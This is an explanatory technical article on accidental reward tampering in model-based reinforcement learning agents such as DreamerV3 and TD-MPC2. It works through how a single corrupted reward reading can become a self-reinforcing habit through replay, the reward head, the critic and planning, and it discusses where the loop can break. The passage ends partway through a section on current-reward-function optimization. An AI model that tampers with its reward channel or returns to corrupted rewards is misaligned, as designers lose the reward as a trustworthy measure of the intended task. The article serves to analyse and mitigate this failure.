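# Accidental reward tampering and its reinforcement in agents that learn their reward predictor online

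## How a reward head comes to be trained on a corrupted reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent acts in its environment, which may be a game, a simulator or the physical world, and receives a number called the reward. Training changes the agent so that it collects more total reward. The designers choose the reward to represent a task, such as driving to an address or keeping a house clean, and treat a high total as a sign that the agent does the task well.

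A faulty sensor or a bug in the scoring program can push the recorded reward above what the designers meant to give, and an agent that is still exploring can run into such a fault by chance. Even one false reading among millions can matter a good deal if the agent learns to predict reward from its own records and acts on those predictions, because the reading can lead the agent back to the place where it occurred.

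### How a model-based agent learns and acts

A model-based agent learns to predict what its environment will do next, whereas a model-free agent learns directly from experience which actions earn reward, without making such predictions. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, gives the usual argument for building a model, which is that the agent can practise on simulated experience and so needs less real experience.

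The drone-flying agent in *Dream to Fly* (2025) goes through a typical cycle. Its policy, the network that picks actions, flies the drone in a simulator. The agent saves each step as a transition, which holds the state, the action, the recorded reward and the next state, in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Batches from the buffer then train the world model, a group of networks that predict what follows from the agent's actions. The reward head is the part of the world model that predicts reward.

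The reward head is trained to predict whatever reward is recorded. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes one such agent, DreamerV3, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats as representative of its type. Its reward head's loss for one transition is −log p(r | s), where r is the recorded reward and p(r | s) is the probability that the head gave to r in state s. Training lowers this loss by moving probability toward r, whether or not r is the reward the designers wanted.

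With a world model the agent can generate imagined rollouts. Starting from a stored state, the policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state and its reward, and the process repeats for a fixed number of steps, sixteen in *Dream to Fly*. Another network, the critic, estimates the total future reward from the state where the rollout stops. In its simplest form the score of a rollout of H steps is

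r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂ₕ₋₁ + γᴴv(sₕ)

where each r̂ is a predicted reward, v(sₕ) is the critic's estimate for the last state (the small h stands for step H), and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Some agents compare rollouts each time they act. Others use rollouts to train the policy beforehand, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls background planning. In both cases every term in the score comes from a network, and no measured reward enters it.

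The agent also has to explore, since it cannot learn about places it never visits. To encourage this, the training objective in *Dream to Fly* includes a term that favors varied actions, which keeps some randomness in the policy.

### Observed reward, intended reward and tampering

The observed reward is the number the agent records at a step, whether or not the reward channel is working properly. The intended reward is the number the designers meant to give at that step. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes this distinction because most of the field does without it. Standard simulators give the agent a reward that its actions cannot corrupt, which *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls the secure feedback assumption. *REALab* drops this assumption in its own simulator by storing the reward as the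 distance between two blocks in the same three-dimensional world as the agent, which can bump into them. Pushing one block corrupts the reward only until the system next writes a value, while pushing the other shifts every later reading.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, write the observed reward in state s as C(s, r), where r is the intended reward and C is a corruption function. When the reward channel works, C returns r unchanged. In their example of a failure, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, so C returns the maximum reward there whatever the robot does.

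Reward tampering is any action that raises the observed reward by changing how the system computes, senses or reports it. The agent can interfere at different points:

- The reward function. A bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and an agent could in principle use it to write its own score. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also count interference with the program's output here.
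- The inputs to the reward function. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a self-driving car finds a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.
- The feedback that trains the reward function. Again hypothetically, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update, which installs a reward function that always pays the maximum.

The term "reward tampering" overlaps with "reward hacking" and "wireheading." In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use "reward hacking" for any exploitation of loopholes in the reward process and divide it into tampering and gaming. In gaming, the reward function runs as written but is badly designed. For instance, a boat in a racing game circles a lagoon hitting the same targets and loses every race. "Wireheading" usually means tampering, and *Does Self-Evaluation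 Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) classes it as a subset of reward hacking. Leike and colleagues point out that a better reward function fixes gaming, whereas tampering may require sturdier hardware and software.

### Tampering by accident

A tampered state is one in which tampering makes the observed reward higher than the intended reward, and each visit to it is a tampering event. The event is deliberate if the agent planned the actions that led there because its world model predicted a higher observed reward from them. It is accidental if the agent took those actions for another reason. For example, the house robot may have stepped into the shower to clean the tiles. An accident can happen whenever the agent can reach a tampered state, even if its world model does not predict the higher reward.

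An agent can come across a corrupted reward while doing its intended task, as well as by wandering randomly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives an example in a modified version of Reacher, a simulated task in which a robot arm must bring its tip to a target that moves between episodes. In the modified version, the agent also collects a one-time bonus of 50 if the tip stays inside a small fixed region for 15 consecutive steps. Random motion almost never keeps the arm still for that long. Yet TD3, a standard model-free algorithm, consistently discovered the bonus once an episode happened to put the target inside the region, because the arm then held its tip there as part of the task. Agents that are better at the task are therefore at more risk of this kind of fault.

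The habit that may follow an accident does not depend on understanding either. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues placed a simple Q-learning agent, which learns a value for each action in each state, on a small grid. One tile had an intended reward of 0.9. Another showed an observed reward of 1 but had an intended reward of 0. The agent received only its own coordinates and the observed reward. After a million steps, averaged over 100 runs, it was collecting an observed reward of 0.923 per step and an intended reward of about 0.009. It stayed on the corrupt tile almost permanently, even though that tile's observed reward was only slightly higher than the good tile's. Adding more good tiles did not help.

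The agent's first visit to the tile is an accident. A trained agent that returns because its predictions favor the tile is tampering deliberately in the sense just given, although it has no concept of a reward channel and has only learned to associate a certain place with a high number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave open how much causal reasoning tampering requires, and remark that "competence often precedes comprehension".

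### From one accident to a habit

A hypothetical robot receives a reward of 0.1 per step for doing its task. A button ten steps away raises the recorded reward to 5 per step while the robot holds it down. When the robot lets go, the reward channel works normally again. The robot receives no reward on the walk to the button, and the intended reward at the button is 0 because the robot does none of its task there. The robot does not initially know what the button does. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, use a similar button, which raises the agent's feedback score, as their example of the simplest kind of tampering.

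If the robot is model-based and keeps training its reward head on observed rewards, an accident can feed on itself in five steps:

1. Exploration reaches the tampered state. A run of random moves takes the robot to the button, and it leans on the button for a few steps.
2. The agent stores the inflated reward. Each of those steps enters the replay buffer as a transition with a reward of 5, in the same format as every other transition.
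3. The reward head trains on it. Whenever a training batch contains one of these transitions, the predicted reward at the button moves toward 5.
4. Planning favors the state. Imagined rollouts that end at the button begin to outscore rollouts in which the robot keeps working. The critic's estimates rise for states along the way, and the policy shifts toward them.
5. New visits add more inflated data. The robot returns, holds the button and records more 5s, which takes the process back to step 2 with a larger share of the buffer corrupted.

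Training tends to correct ordinary errors in the reward head. Suppose the head wrongly predicts 5 for an empty corner of the room. Planning sends the robot there, the robot records 0, and training lowers the prediction. At the button, however, the robot records a corrupted reward of 5, which matches the prediction. By then the head accurately predicts observed reward, so the problem doesn't show up in its training loss. Collecting more data doesn't help either, because this corruption is a bias that recurs on every visit, unlike random noise, which averages out.

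The robot also has nothing to compare the reading with. Uesato and colleagues note that a standard agent receives feedback only on the action it has just taken, so if the action tampers with the feedback, the agent never gets an uncorrupted judgement of that action.

If a reward model is updated from the observed reward, an agent that corrupts that reward also corrupts the updates. For this reason, Opryshko and colleagues expected a reward model that kept updating to "simply fit the hacking bonus", and in one comparison they froze the model before the agent had encountered any tampering. In Reacher, the agent with the frozen model did as well as one trained on the intended reward. Freezing the model goes against the common advice to update it while the agent trains. Leike and colleagues give that advice because agents learn to exploit a frozen model. In an Atari experiment that they reproduce,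 the agent's score under a frozen model kept climbing while its real game score collapsed. Their remedy, however, relies on a user who sees the loophole and supplies corrected feedback.

The experiments cover only parts of the loop. Q-learning and TD3 have no world model, so the grid and Reacher results show that recorded reward alone can turn accidental tampering into a habit. It is fairly safe to infer from the training procedure that a reward head and imagined rollouts would lead to the same habit, but there is little basis for estimating how quickly.

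### Where the loop can break

Accidental tampering may not reinforce itself. A few corrupted transitions in a large buffer may barely change the reward head's predictions. Even if the head does predict a high reward at the button, planning may not lead the agent there, because the button is too far away or the world model predicts the route too poorly. A developer can estimate whether either obstacle applies from the agent's settings, then place a harmless button in a simulator to see whether the agent returns to it.

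The most direct intervention is to secure the reward channel, so that step 1 cannot happen. It is worth doing, but it protects only against faults that somebody has foreseen, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely as agents grow more capable. The remaining interventions accept that an accident will happen and act on what follows:

- Rules for the replay buffer act between steps 2 and 3. They decide which transitions the agent keeps and how often training repeats them.
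- Pessimism acts between steps 3 and 4. It lowers a predicted reward or value where the agent's data leave it uncertain, so that a handful of visits cannot dominate planning. Current-reward-function optimization, in which the agent judges future states by the reward function it has now, also works at this point.
- Independent checks compare the observed reward with a source that the agent cannot corrupt, either before the agent stores the transition or before the reward head trains on it. They supply the comparison that the robot at the button lacks.
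- Forecasting acts between steps 1 and 2. The method of Opryshko and colleagues trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new transition and one without, and discards the transition if learning from it would lead to behavior that the agent's present reward model and value estimates score lower.

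## Estimating how far one event moves the reward head

How far a few false readings move the reward head depends on how the loss responds to an unusually large reward, how often training replays the event, and whether the head can distinguish the tampered state from ordinary ones. A developer can work out the first two from the agent's settings, but the third is harder to predict because it depends on the environment. DreamerV3 is a good worked example because its settings are public and many later agents reuse its parts.

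### The reward head in DreamerV3

At each step DreamerV3 summarizes its situation in a model state with two parts. The recurrent state h carries information forward from earlier steps, and z encodes the current input, such as a camera image. The reward head is a small network that takes h and z and gives a probability to each of a fixed set of reward values, or bins. Hafner and colleagues space the bins exponentially:

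B = symexp(−20), …, symexp(+20), where symexp(x) = sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1)

The same head can therefore represent a reward of 0.1 and a reward of several hundred million. The predicted reward is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities:

r̂ = Σ pᵢbᵢ

A recorded reward r usually falls between two bins. The training target, twohot(r), splits a total weight of 1 between those two bins so that their weighted average equals r, and gives every other bin 0. The loss, known as the symexp two-hot loss, is the cross-entropy between target and prediction:

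L = −Σ twohot(r)ᵢ log pᵢ

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier account of the agent, uses 255 bins. With these bins, the false reading of 5 at the robot's button falls between bins at 4.65 and 5.62, which get weights of 0.64 and 0.36.

The gradient shows how hard one training example pushes on the network. For the output that belongs to bin i, before the softmax function turns outputs into probabilities, it is

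∂L/∂fᵢ = pᵢ − twohot(r)ᵢ

Both terms lie between 0 and 1, and each sums to 1 over the bins, so the absolute values of the gradient never add up to more than 2, however large r is. If the head was certain of a reward of 0 at the button, readings of 5 and 5,000 both produce a total of exactly 2. The size of the reading only determines which bins gain probability.

The predicted reward still depends on the size of the reading, because it is the sum of each bin's value multiplied by its probability. Raising the prediction at the button from 0 to 1 requires moving 20% of the probability to the bins around 5, but only 0.02% to the bins around 5,000. A larger false reading can therefore affect planning after much less training.

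### One outlier under different losses

Other agents train their reward heads with different losses. The squared loss is half the square of the prediction error. The Huber loss is the same for small errors but grows linearly beyond a threshold. A clipped loss stops growing beyond the threshold. The symlog squared loss applies the squared loss to a compressed reward, symlog(r) = sign(r) ln(|r| + 1).

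The table compares these losses for a head that predicts 0 at the button and then trains on a false reading of 5 or 5,000. The "pull" columns give the size of the gradient at the network's output, summed over the bins for the two-hot loss. The "settles at" columns give the prediction that minimizes the loss. They assume that the head cannot tell the button from ordinary states, and that 5 of the 1,000 stored steps in this group have the false reading and the rest have a reward of 0.

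| Loss | Pull of a 5 | Pull of a 5,000 | Settles at (5) | Settles at (5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 5 | 5,000 | 0.025 | 25 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Clipped, threshold 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Symlog squared | 1.8 | 8.5 | 0.009 | 0.044 |
| Symexp two-hot | 2 | 2 | 0.025 | 25 |

Like the Huber loss, the two-hot loss limits the gradient from an outlier, but the prediction still converges to the mean of the recorded rewards, as it would under squared loss. The bounded gradient therefore doesn't protect against a rare, very large reading if training continues long enough. The prediction also depends on the version of DreamerV3. The 2023 version averages the bins on the compressed scale and then expands the result, which gives the much lower figures in the symlog row, while the later version averages the expanded bins.

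If the reward head can distinguish the button from other inputs, training with any loss in the table except the clipped one eventually moves its prediction for the button to the full false reading, though the Huber loss takes longer than the others.

A loss that gives less weight to outliers also gives less weight to genuine rewards that are rare and large. Hafner and colleagues note that the squared loss can diverge on large targets, whereas Huber and absolute-error losses make learning stagnate. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) switched DreamerV3's reward head to an absolute-error loss on RoboDesk, where a simulated robot at a desk earns a bonus of 300 for each completed task. The agent performed significantly worse at the tasks after the switch.

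"Clipping" can also refer to two other operations. Some agents truncate the reward itself, for instance to the range from −1 to 1. The button would then give a reward of 1 per step, which is still ten times what the robot receives for its work. DreamerV3 clips gradients rather than rewards. When the norm of a weight matrix's gradient exceeds 30% of the norm of the matrix, the optimizer scales the gradient down. This limits the size of a single update but leaves the target unchanged, so later updates continue in the same direction.

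### How often training replays the event

DreamerV3 sets its amount of training through the replay ratio k, which Hafner and colleagues define as the number of time steps trained on for each time step collected, not counting action repeat (holding one action for several frames). In their Atari example, k is 32, each action lasts 4 frames, and a batch contains 16 sequences of 64 steps. One batch is 1,024 steps, so the agent makes one gradient update every 32 of its own steps, or every 128 frames. k has the same meaning in the following calculation, provided that the developer counts the agent's own steps and not frames.

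Suppose the agent stores a step at time t of a run of N steps, and the buffer is large enough to keep everything. When the buffer contains n steps, each new step brings k replayed steps. Under uniform sampling, every stored step can expect k/n of them. Adding this up from time t to the end of the run gives

k(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) ≈ k ln(N/t)

With k = 32, t = 100,000 and N = 1,000,000, the expected number of replays is 32 × ln 10, or about 74. The actual number can differ from this by about 9 in either direction through chance.

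In a full first-in-first-out buffer with room for C steps, each stored step can expect k/C replays per new step and stays for C new steps. It therefore gets k replays over its lifetime, whatever the size of the buffer. A step that enters while the buffer is still filling gets more:

k(ln(C/t) + t/C)

Hafner and colleagues list a replay buffer capacity of 5 million steps, so the one-million-step run never fills the buffer. The same event at t = 100,000 would be replayed about 126 times in a run long enough for the buffer to discard it.

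DreamerV3 departs slightly from uniform sampling by putting newly collected sequences in each batch first and filling the rest with random ones. If every new step passes through the queue of new sequences once, the count becomes 1 + 31 ln(N/t), or about 72 in the example. The queue affects timing more than the count, because the head trains on the false reading almost immediately and the first random replay comes roughly 3,000 steps later.

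Early events get far more replays than late ones. An event at step 10,000 of the same run would get about 147, and an event at step 900,000 only about 3. The replay ratio also varies by task. Hafner and colleagues use 32 for Minecraft, 128 for a low-data version of Atari, and 512 for simulated robot control. At 512, an event one tenth of the way through a run gets about 1,180 replays. Prioritized sampling can raise the number further. *DreamerV3-XP* (Bierling, Pasero and colleagues, 2025), for example, samples high-return sequences more often.

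Papers do not always report the same ratio. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) lists an update-to-data ratio of 1 for its agent, or one gradient update per step. Each update covers 256 short sequences of about three steps, so k is roughly 768. The paper also lists a ratio of 512 for DreamerV3, but this appears to be DreamerV3's replay ratio, which amounts to only one update every two steps.

If the robot leans on the button for five steps at t = 100,000, the head trains on a false reading about 370 times by the end of the run. The five steps are consecutive and usually enter a batch together, so these replays fall into fewer than 100 of the roughly 28,000 later updates. Each of those batches also contains about a thousand other steps. The count shows how many chances the head has to learn the false reward, but not whether it does.

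### Distinct and ordinary-looking tampered states

Training on one state also changes the predictions for others. Considering only the weights of the head's last layer, and plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one update on the tampered state s changes the output for bin i at another state s′ by

η(twohot(r)ᵢ − pᵢ) a(s)·a(s′)

where a(s) is the list of activations that the last layer receives in state s. The change at s′ is large when the two lists are similar and close to zero when they have little in common.

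If the button lights up when the robot presses it, or stands in a corner that the robot rarely sees, the activations for the button may differ from those for other states. The head can then memorize a high reward for the button without changing its other predictions. Few other examples lower the predicted reward for the button, so even a few dozen replays may be enough for the head to memorize it.

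If the pressed button looks like any other piece of wall, the two-hot loss moves the head's prediction toward the average of the false readings and the ordinary rewards recorded near walls. In the table's example, five readings of 5 among 1,000 steps raise the prediction to only 0.025, but they raise it for all 1,000 steps. The error shrinks as the robot passes more walls and records more zeros. It can last longer in places that resemble the button but that the robot seldom visits, because the buffer contains few readings from them to correct it.

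The world model determines which situations count as similar. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on learning to reconstruct its inputs, and much less on the training signal from rewards and values. The model state will therefore probably include a visible change at the button. It will reflect a relay closing behind the wall only if the relay affects something the robot can sense.

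The best evidence on how DreamerV3 handles rare rewards comes from genuine rewards. Lee and colleagues compared recorded and predicted rewards on four tasks and found that the head missed many of the rare ones. In Crafter, a simple two-dimensional survival game, it missed most of them. The frames just before and after a reward often look almost identical, as when a block first touches the inside of a bin. Lee and colleagues suggest that predicting the reward one step too early or too late gives the head a higher loss than predicting no reward. Their Crafter measure counts a prediction as correct only if it exceeds half the true reward at the exact step, so some of the misses may be rewards that the head spread over several steps.

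Their attempts to fix the problem help to show what limits the head:

- More replays helped somewhat. When half of the training sequences contained a rare reward, the agent did better on RoboDesk, but it still learned more slowly than with the remedy that Lee and colleagues propose.
- A larger head made almost no difference. They tried up to six layers of 1,280 units instead of four layers of 768.
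- Smoothing worked best on most tasks. Before storing an episode, the agent spreads each reward over neighboring steps, so that a prediction slightly too early or too late costs little.

The head may therefore not learn a false reward even if the event is replayed many times. But a button the robot can hold down is easier to learn than a one-step bonus, because timing matters less when the reading stays high for several steps.

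Techniques that help the reward head learn rare genuine rewards are likely to help it learn false ones too. Smoothing would spread a false reading to the steps leading up to the button. In Crafter, the smoothing methods that draw on future rewards also made the head predict rewards where there were none, and the agent played worse. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) instead groups episodes by their total reward and weights each group's loss by the inverse square root of its frequency. In a buffer of 10,000 episodes, a single tampered episode with an unusual total would get about 100 times the weight of an episode from a group that makes up nearly the whole buffer.

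### When the tampering persists

So far the reading has returned to normal as soon as the robot releases the button. Suppose instead that the button jams at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode and adds 5 to every reading until the episode ends. The robot goes back to work and records 5.1 per step for the same actions that earned 0.1 before. The buffer ends up with 800 inflated transitions, nearly all from ordinary states.

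A reward head that receives only the current situation cannot connect these readings to the button, so it averages them with the normal readings from the same places. If the robot spent the 800 steps at the sink, and the buffer contains 10,000 steps there in total, the predicted reward at the sink rises by 0.4. This is four times the robot's normal reward, so planning may favor the sink although nothing is wrong with the sink. This error, like other ordinary errors in the head, tends to correct itself in later episodes, when the button is not jammed.

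A model with memory can correctly learn that rewards are high everywhere after a press. In DreamerV3, the recurrent state h could record that a press has happened. Imagined rollouts that include a press would then predict a reward of 5.1 per step for the work that follows, and new presses would confirm the prediction. Better attribution makes this fault more dangerous because the agent learns which action to repeat.

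DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps. Stored model states can bring older information into a sequence, but the training signal doesn't reach back past the sequence's first step, so the network isn't directly trained to remember a press from 200 steps earlier. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that poor long-term memory may also explain why DreamerV3 only occasionally finds diamonds in Minecraft. TD-MPC2 encodes each observation separately and carries no memory from one real step to the next. Its reward head could link the later readings to the press only if the jammed button, or some other trace of the fault, stayed visible.

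### A second route through the critic

In the current version of DreamerV3, a false reward can affect the critic even if the reward head fails to learn it. The critic trains mainly on imagined rollouts, where the head supplies the rewards. It also trains on sequences from the replay buffer, using the rewards that the agent recorded, with a loss weight of 0.3 compared with 1 for the imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues added this replay loss to improve value estimates where rewards are hard to predict.

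For both kinds of sequence, the critic's target is the λ-return, which mixes rewards with value estimates:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward, vₜ is a value estimate, and cₜ is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise. On replayed sequences, rₜ is the recorded reward and the value estimates come from imagined rollouts that start at the replayed states. DreamerV3 sets γ to 0.997 and λ to 0.95, so a false reward loses about 5% of its effect with each step back in time. One reading of 5 raises the target by 5 at the button and by 2.9 ten steps earlier, where the robot left its work.

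Imagined rollouts counteract this effect as long as the head predicts no reward at the button. If each replay of the button contributes one target of each kind, the critic settles at about 23% (0.3/1.3) of the inflation. This figure is rough because other rollouts pass through the same states, and because the imagined targets include the critic's own estimates, which bring back some of the inflation.

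The critic can also learn to value a button press that causes a lasting fault, even when the reward head cannot link the fault to the press. After the button jams, each later reading in the replayed sequence adds to the critic's target at the moment of the press. If the press comes near the start of a 64-step sequence, an extra 5 per step adds roughly 90 to that target. This can happen even if no part of the model retains information about the press afterwards.

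A developer needs to check which version of the code an agent runs. Lee and colleagues worked with the 2023 version and describe a critic trained only on signals from the reward model. Where the newer loss is active, recorded rewards would still reach the critic even if the reward head were frozen.

### Which later agents are exposed

TD-MPC2 is exposed by both routes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still counts it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, such as moving robot limbs. It alternates between acting and training on uniform samples from a buffer of one million steps, and its reward head trains on the recorded rewards with a cross-entropy loss over 101 bins. Its value networks use recorded rewards as well, with the target

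q = r + γQ(z′, a′)

where z′ is the encoded next state and a′ is the action that the policy proposes there. The planner adds up predicted rewards for only three steps and leaves everything later to the value networks. For a button ten steps away, the recorded rewards that train those networks are therefore likely to matter more than the reward head.

Hansen and colleagues also train versions of TD-MPC2 on fixed datasets covering up to 80 tasks. The agent does not explore during this training, so it cannot come across a fault by accident. They then fine-tune one such agent on new tasks through online reinforcement learning, which makes such an accident possible.

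Variants of DreamerV3 generally inherit its online training. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) keeps the standard training objective and adds a term that steers predicted transitions toward higher rewards to help the agent explore when rewards are rare. Once the reward head has learned a false reward, this term could also make the world model overestimate how easily the agent can reach that reward.

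Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, learns to play Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). Its reward head is trained on events logged in those recordings, again with the two-hot loss. The reward head then stays fixed while the agent practices only in imagination, updating only its policy and value heads. Because the agent records no new rewards, it cannot start the loop. Recorded rewards cannot affect the value head directly either, because it trains only on predicted rewards.

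Errors in the dataset would still affect Dreamer 4. Half of the sequences that train its reward head show a player completing one of the tasks, so training would replay a falsely logged success more often than uniform sampling would. Hafner and colleagues suggest corrective online data as future work. If such data updated the reward head, Dreamer 4 would face the same problem as DreamerV3.

Some recent robot-training systems replace the reward head with a separate success detector. *WMPO* (2025) trains a classifier on real video clips, using the final clips of successful attempts as positive examples. *WoVR* (2026) trains one on labeled success states. A corrupted reward sensor cannot directly affect either classifier unless it also supplies the labels. Each classifier outputs only yes or no, so a false success counts for no more than a real one. However, *WMPO* balances positive and negative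 examples in every batch, so a false success label would have more influence when real successes are rare.

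## Working out whether the agent will return to the tampered state

A false reward in the reward head changes the robot's behavior only if going back to the button scores higher than staying at work. This can happen even if the head has only partly learned the false reward, and a developer can calculate how much it must learn from a few of the robot's settings.

### How large the predicted reward must be

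Suppose the robot discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and its episodes are long enough to treat as endless. Working earns 0.1 per step, so staying at work is worth

0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

Walking to the button takes ten steps without reward. After that the robot records 5 per step for as long as it holds the button down, which is worth

0.99¹⁰ × 5 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 452

Replacing the 5 with an unknown prediction x gives the point at which the two plans score the same. The button comes out ahead if

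x > 0.1 / 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

This is only about 2% of the inflated reward. A two-hot head like DreamerV3's reaches this value once it has moved about 2% of its probability to the bins around 5.

The robot has much less reason to return if a press gives only one false reading per episode. It would walk ten steps, press for one step and walk ten steps back, giving up 21 steps of reward worth about 1.9. The false reading comes ten steps into the detour, so it has to exceed 1.9 / 0.99¹⁰, or about 2.1, to make the detour worthwhile. A reading of 5 is large enough, but the head would have to learn at least 42% of it. The robot would also make the detour only once per episode and otherwise do its job.

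For work that earns w per step, a button d steps away and a discount factor γ, the general conditions are

held button: x > w / γᵈ

one-time bonus: x > w(1 − γ²ᵈ⁺¹) / ((1 − γ)γᵈ)

The table gives the predicted reward needed when work earns 0.1 per step. Hafner and colleagues set DreamerV3's default discount factor to 0.997, which makes distant faults more attractive.

| Distance to the button | Held button, γ = 0.99 | Held button, γ = 0.997 | One-time bonus, γ = 0.99 | One-time bonus, γ = 0.997 |
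|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 steps | 0.27 | 0.14 | 24 | 20 |
| 300 steps | 2.0 | 0.25 | 203 | 69 |

If a button gives a reward of 5 per step while held, walking back to it is worthwhile from up to about 390 steps away at a discount of 0.99, and from up to about 1,300 steps away at 0.997. Returning is less worthwhile near the end of an episode. With only 20 steps left and a discount of 0.99, the robot would need a predicted reward of 0.21 per step to return, instead of 0.11.

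The threshold also shows when an ordinary-looking button is harmless. After five false readings among 1,000, the head predicts a reward of 0.025, which is well below the threshold. Passing it would take more than 20 such readings. Even then, the head would predict the same reward for every similar stretch of wall, so the robot would go to the nearest one and record 0, which would lower the prediction again.

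### How planning amplifies a false reward

These thresholds assume that the agent estimates values accurately and follows the best plan. DreamerV3 must learn to do both in training, because it samples each action from its policy without looking ahead. It plans only in imagined rollouts, which start from replayed states and last 15 steps (16 states).

A single accident can give the policy a lot of imagined practice at returning to the button. The robot's visit left at least 15 useful steps in the buffer, ten from the approach and five from the button. At a replay ratio of 32, a step stored one tenth of the way through a million-step run is replayed about 74 times. If every replayed state starts a rollout, about 1,100 rollouts begin at the button or within ten steps of it, and the policy practices there for nearly 17,000 imagined steps. None of this requires the robot to go back. Uniform sampling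 replays the rest of the buffer at the same rate, so the button's share of the practice is no larger than its share of the data, but the policy can still learn the whole route before the robot's second real visit.

The policy learns from the imagined actions it samples, and training makes an action more likely if its return beats the critic's estimate. The robot therefore probably learns to stay at the button first, then to return to it from progressively farther away. In rollouts that start with the robot leaning on the button, the policy learns to keep leaning. The critic's estimate for that state rises, which raises the return of rollouts that start one or two steps away and end there. The same process then repeats from states farther back along the route.

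The critic also accounts for reward beyond the end of a short rollout. Without a critic, a 15-step rollout that reached the button after ten steps would have only five steps left to collect reward. The predicted reward at the button would have to exceed 0.32 for the agent to return, and a button 15 or more steps away would add nothing to any rollout. With a critic that has learned the full false reward, the button state has a value of 500 at a discount of 0.99, and a state 40 steps away still has a value of about 334. A rollout that only moves a little closer to the button then scores well.

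DreamerV3's return normalization can strengthen the effect further. The weight that an imagined action gets in policy training is

(R − v) / max(1, S)

where R is the estimated return, v is the critic's estimate, and S is a running average of the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch. Hafner and colleagues chose percentiles because dividing by the gap between the smallest and largest returns would shrink ordinary returns too much whenever a few outliers occurred.

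Suppose that ordinary returns mostly lie between 8 and 10, so that S is 2, and that the reward head has learned the false reward of 5 while the critic still predicts a return of 10 at the button. A rollout that stays there for 15 steps has an estimated return about 50 higher than the critic predicts. As long as fewer than 5% of the returns in a batch are this high, they don't affect S, and the action gets a weight of about 25, compared with at most about 1 for ordinary actions. Dividing by the full range of returns instead of S would give the action at the button a weight of about 1 too.

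Gradient clipping and the optimizer limit how far a single update can move the policy, and the weight shrinks as the critic's estimates catch up with the returns. The button is therefore more likely to dominate the direction of some updates than to completely change the policy in a single update. Once more than 5% of returns involve the button, S rises into the hundreds. A difference of 1 between a good and a bad way of doing the task then gets a weight of around 0.002, down from 0.5, so the policy may also get worse at its task. Removing the normalization would hurt performance. When Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's robustness techniques one at a time, it was among those that mattered most.

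### Self-correcting and self-confirming errors

An agent that returns to a place because of a false prediction also collects new data there. Whether this helps depends on the source of the error:

| Error | Source | Observed reward on the next visit | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False generalization | The head extrapolates from places that look similar | Low | The prediction falls |
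| One-off glitch | The reward channel misfires once, whatever the robot does | Low | The prediction falls |
| Repeatable tampering | The robot's action corrupts the reward channel | High | The prediction stays high or rises |

False generalization is common early in training. Hafner and colleagues found that randomly initialized reward heads and critics could predict large rewards that did not exist, which delayed learning. They now initialize the output weights of both networks to zero. Without this fix, the agent still learned eventually, because the rewards it recorded contradicted the predictions.

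For a glitch, the threshold determines how much contrary evidence is needed. Suppose the head can distinguish the button from other places and its prediction there settles at the average of the readings. After one false reading of 5, the robot has to record 45 zeros at the button to bring the average below 0.11. After five false readings, it needs 222. A robot that stays at the button expecting a reward can collect that many in a visit or two, although the head needs some time to train on them. This correction assumes that the visit does no damage.

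When the tampering is repeatable, every visit adds more 5s, so the average stays at 5. Further training of the reward head therefore corrects the errors in the first two rows of the table but reinforces the one in the last row.

The fault need not work every time, either. If holding the button inflates only one reading in 45, the average recorded reward is still just above 0.11, which is more than the robot records by working. A mostly normal reward at a suspicious location therefore does not show that the agent will stop returning there.

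In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems modeled on the brain, describes why such a prediction then persists. In his account, the difference between expected and received reward drives learning. The first feature of the world to predict a reward accurately removes that difference, so learning stops and the feature keeps its value. For the robot, this feature is probably the pressed button's appearance or location, so the robot would not be seeking a high reading as such.

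If a technician disconnects the button, the robot will keep visiting it for a while, record readings of zero, and lose the habit. An agent that pursued the reading itself might instead look for another way to raise it.

### Planning with the present reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyze a design that removes one incentive to tamper. A standard model-based agent predicts the rewards it will receive and chooses the policy π that maximizes their expected sum:

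E[Rₜ₊₁ + … + Rₘ | sₜ, π]

Under current-reward-function optimization, an idea they trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, the agent predicts only future states. It then scores those states with the reward function it has now, whose parameters are θₜ:

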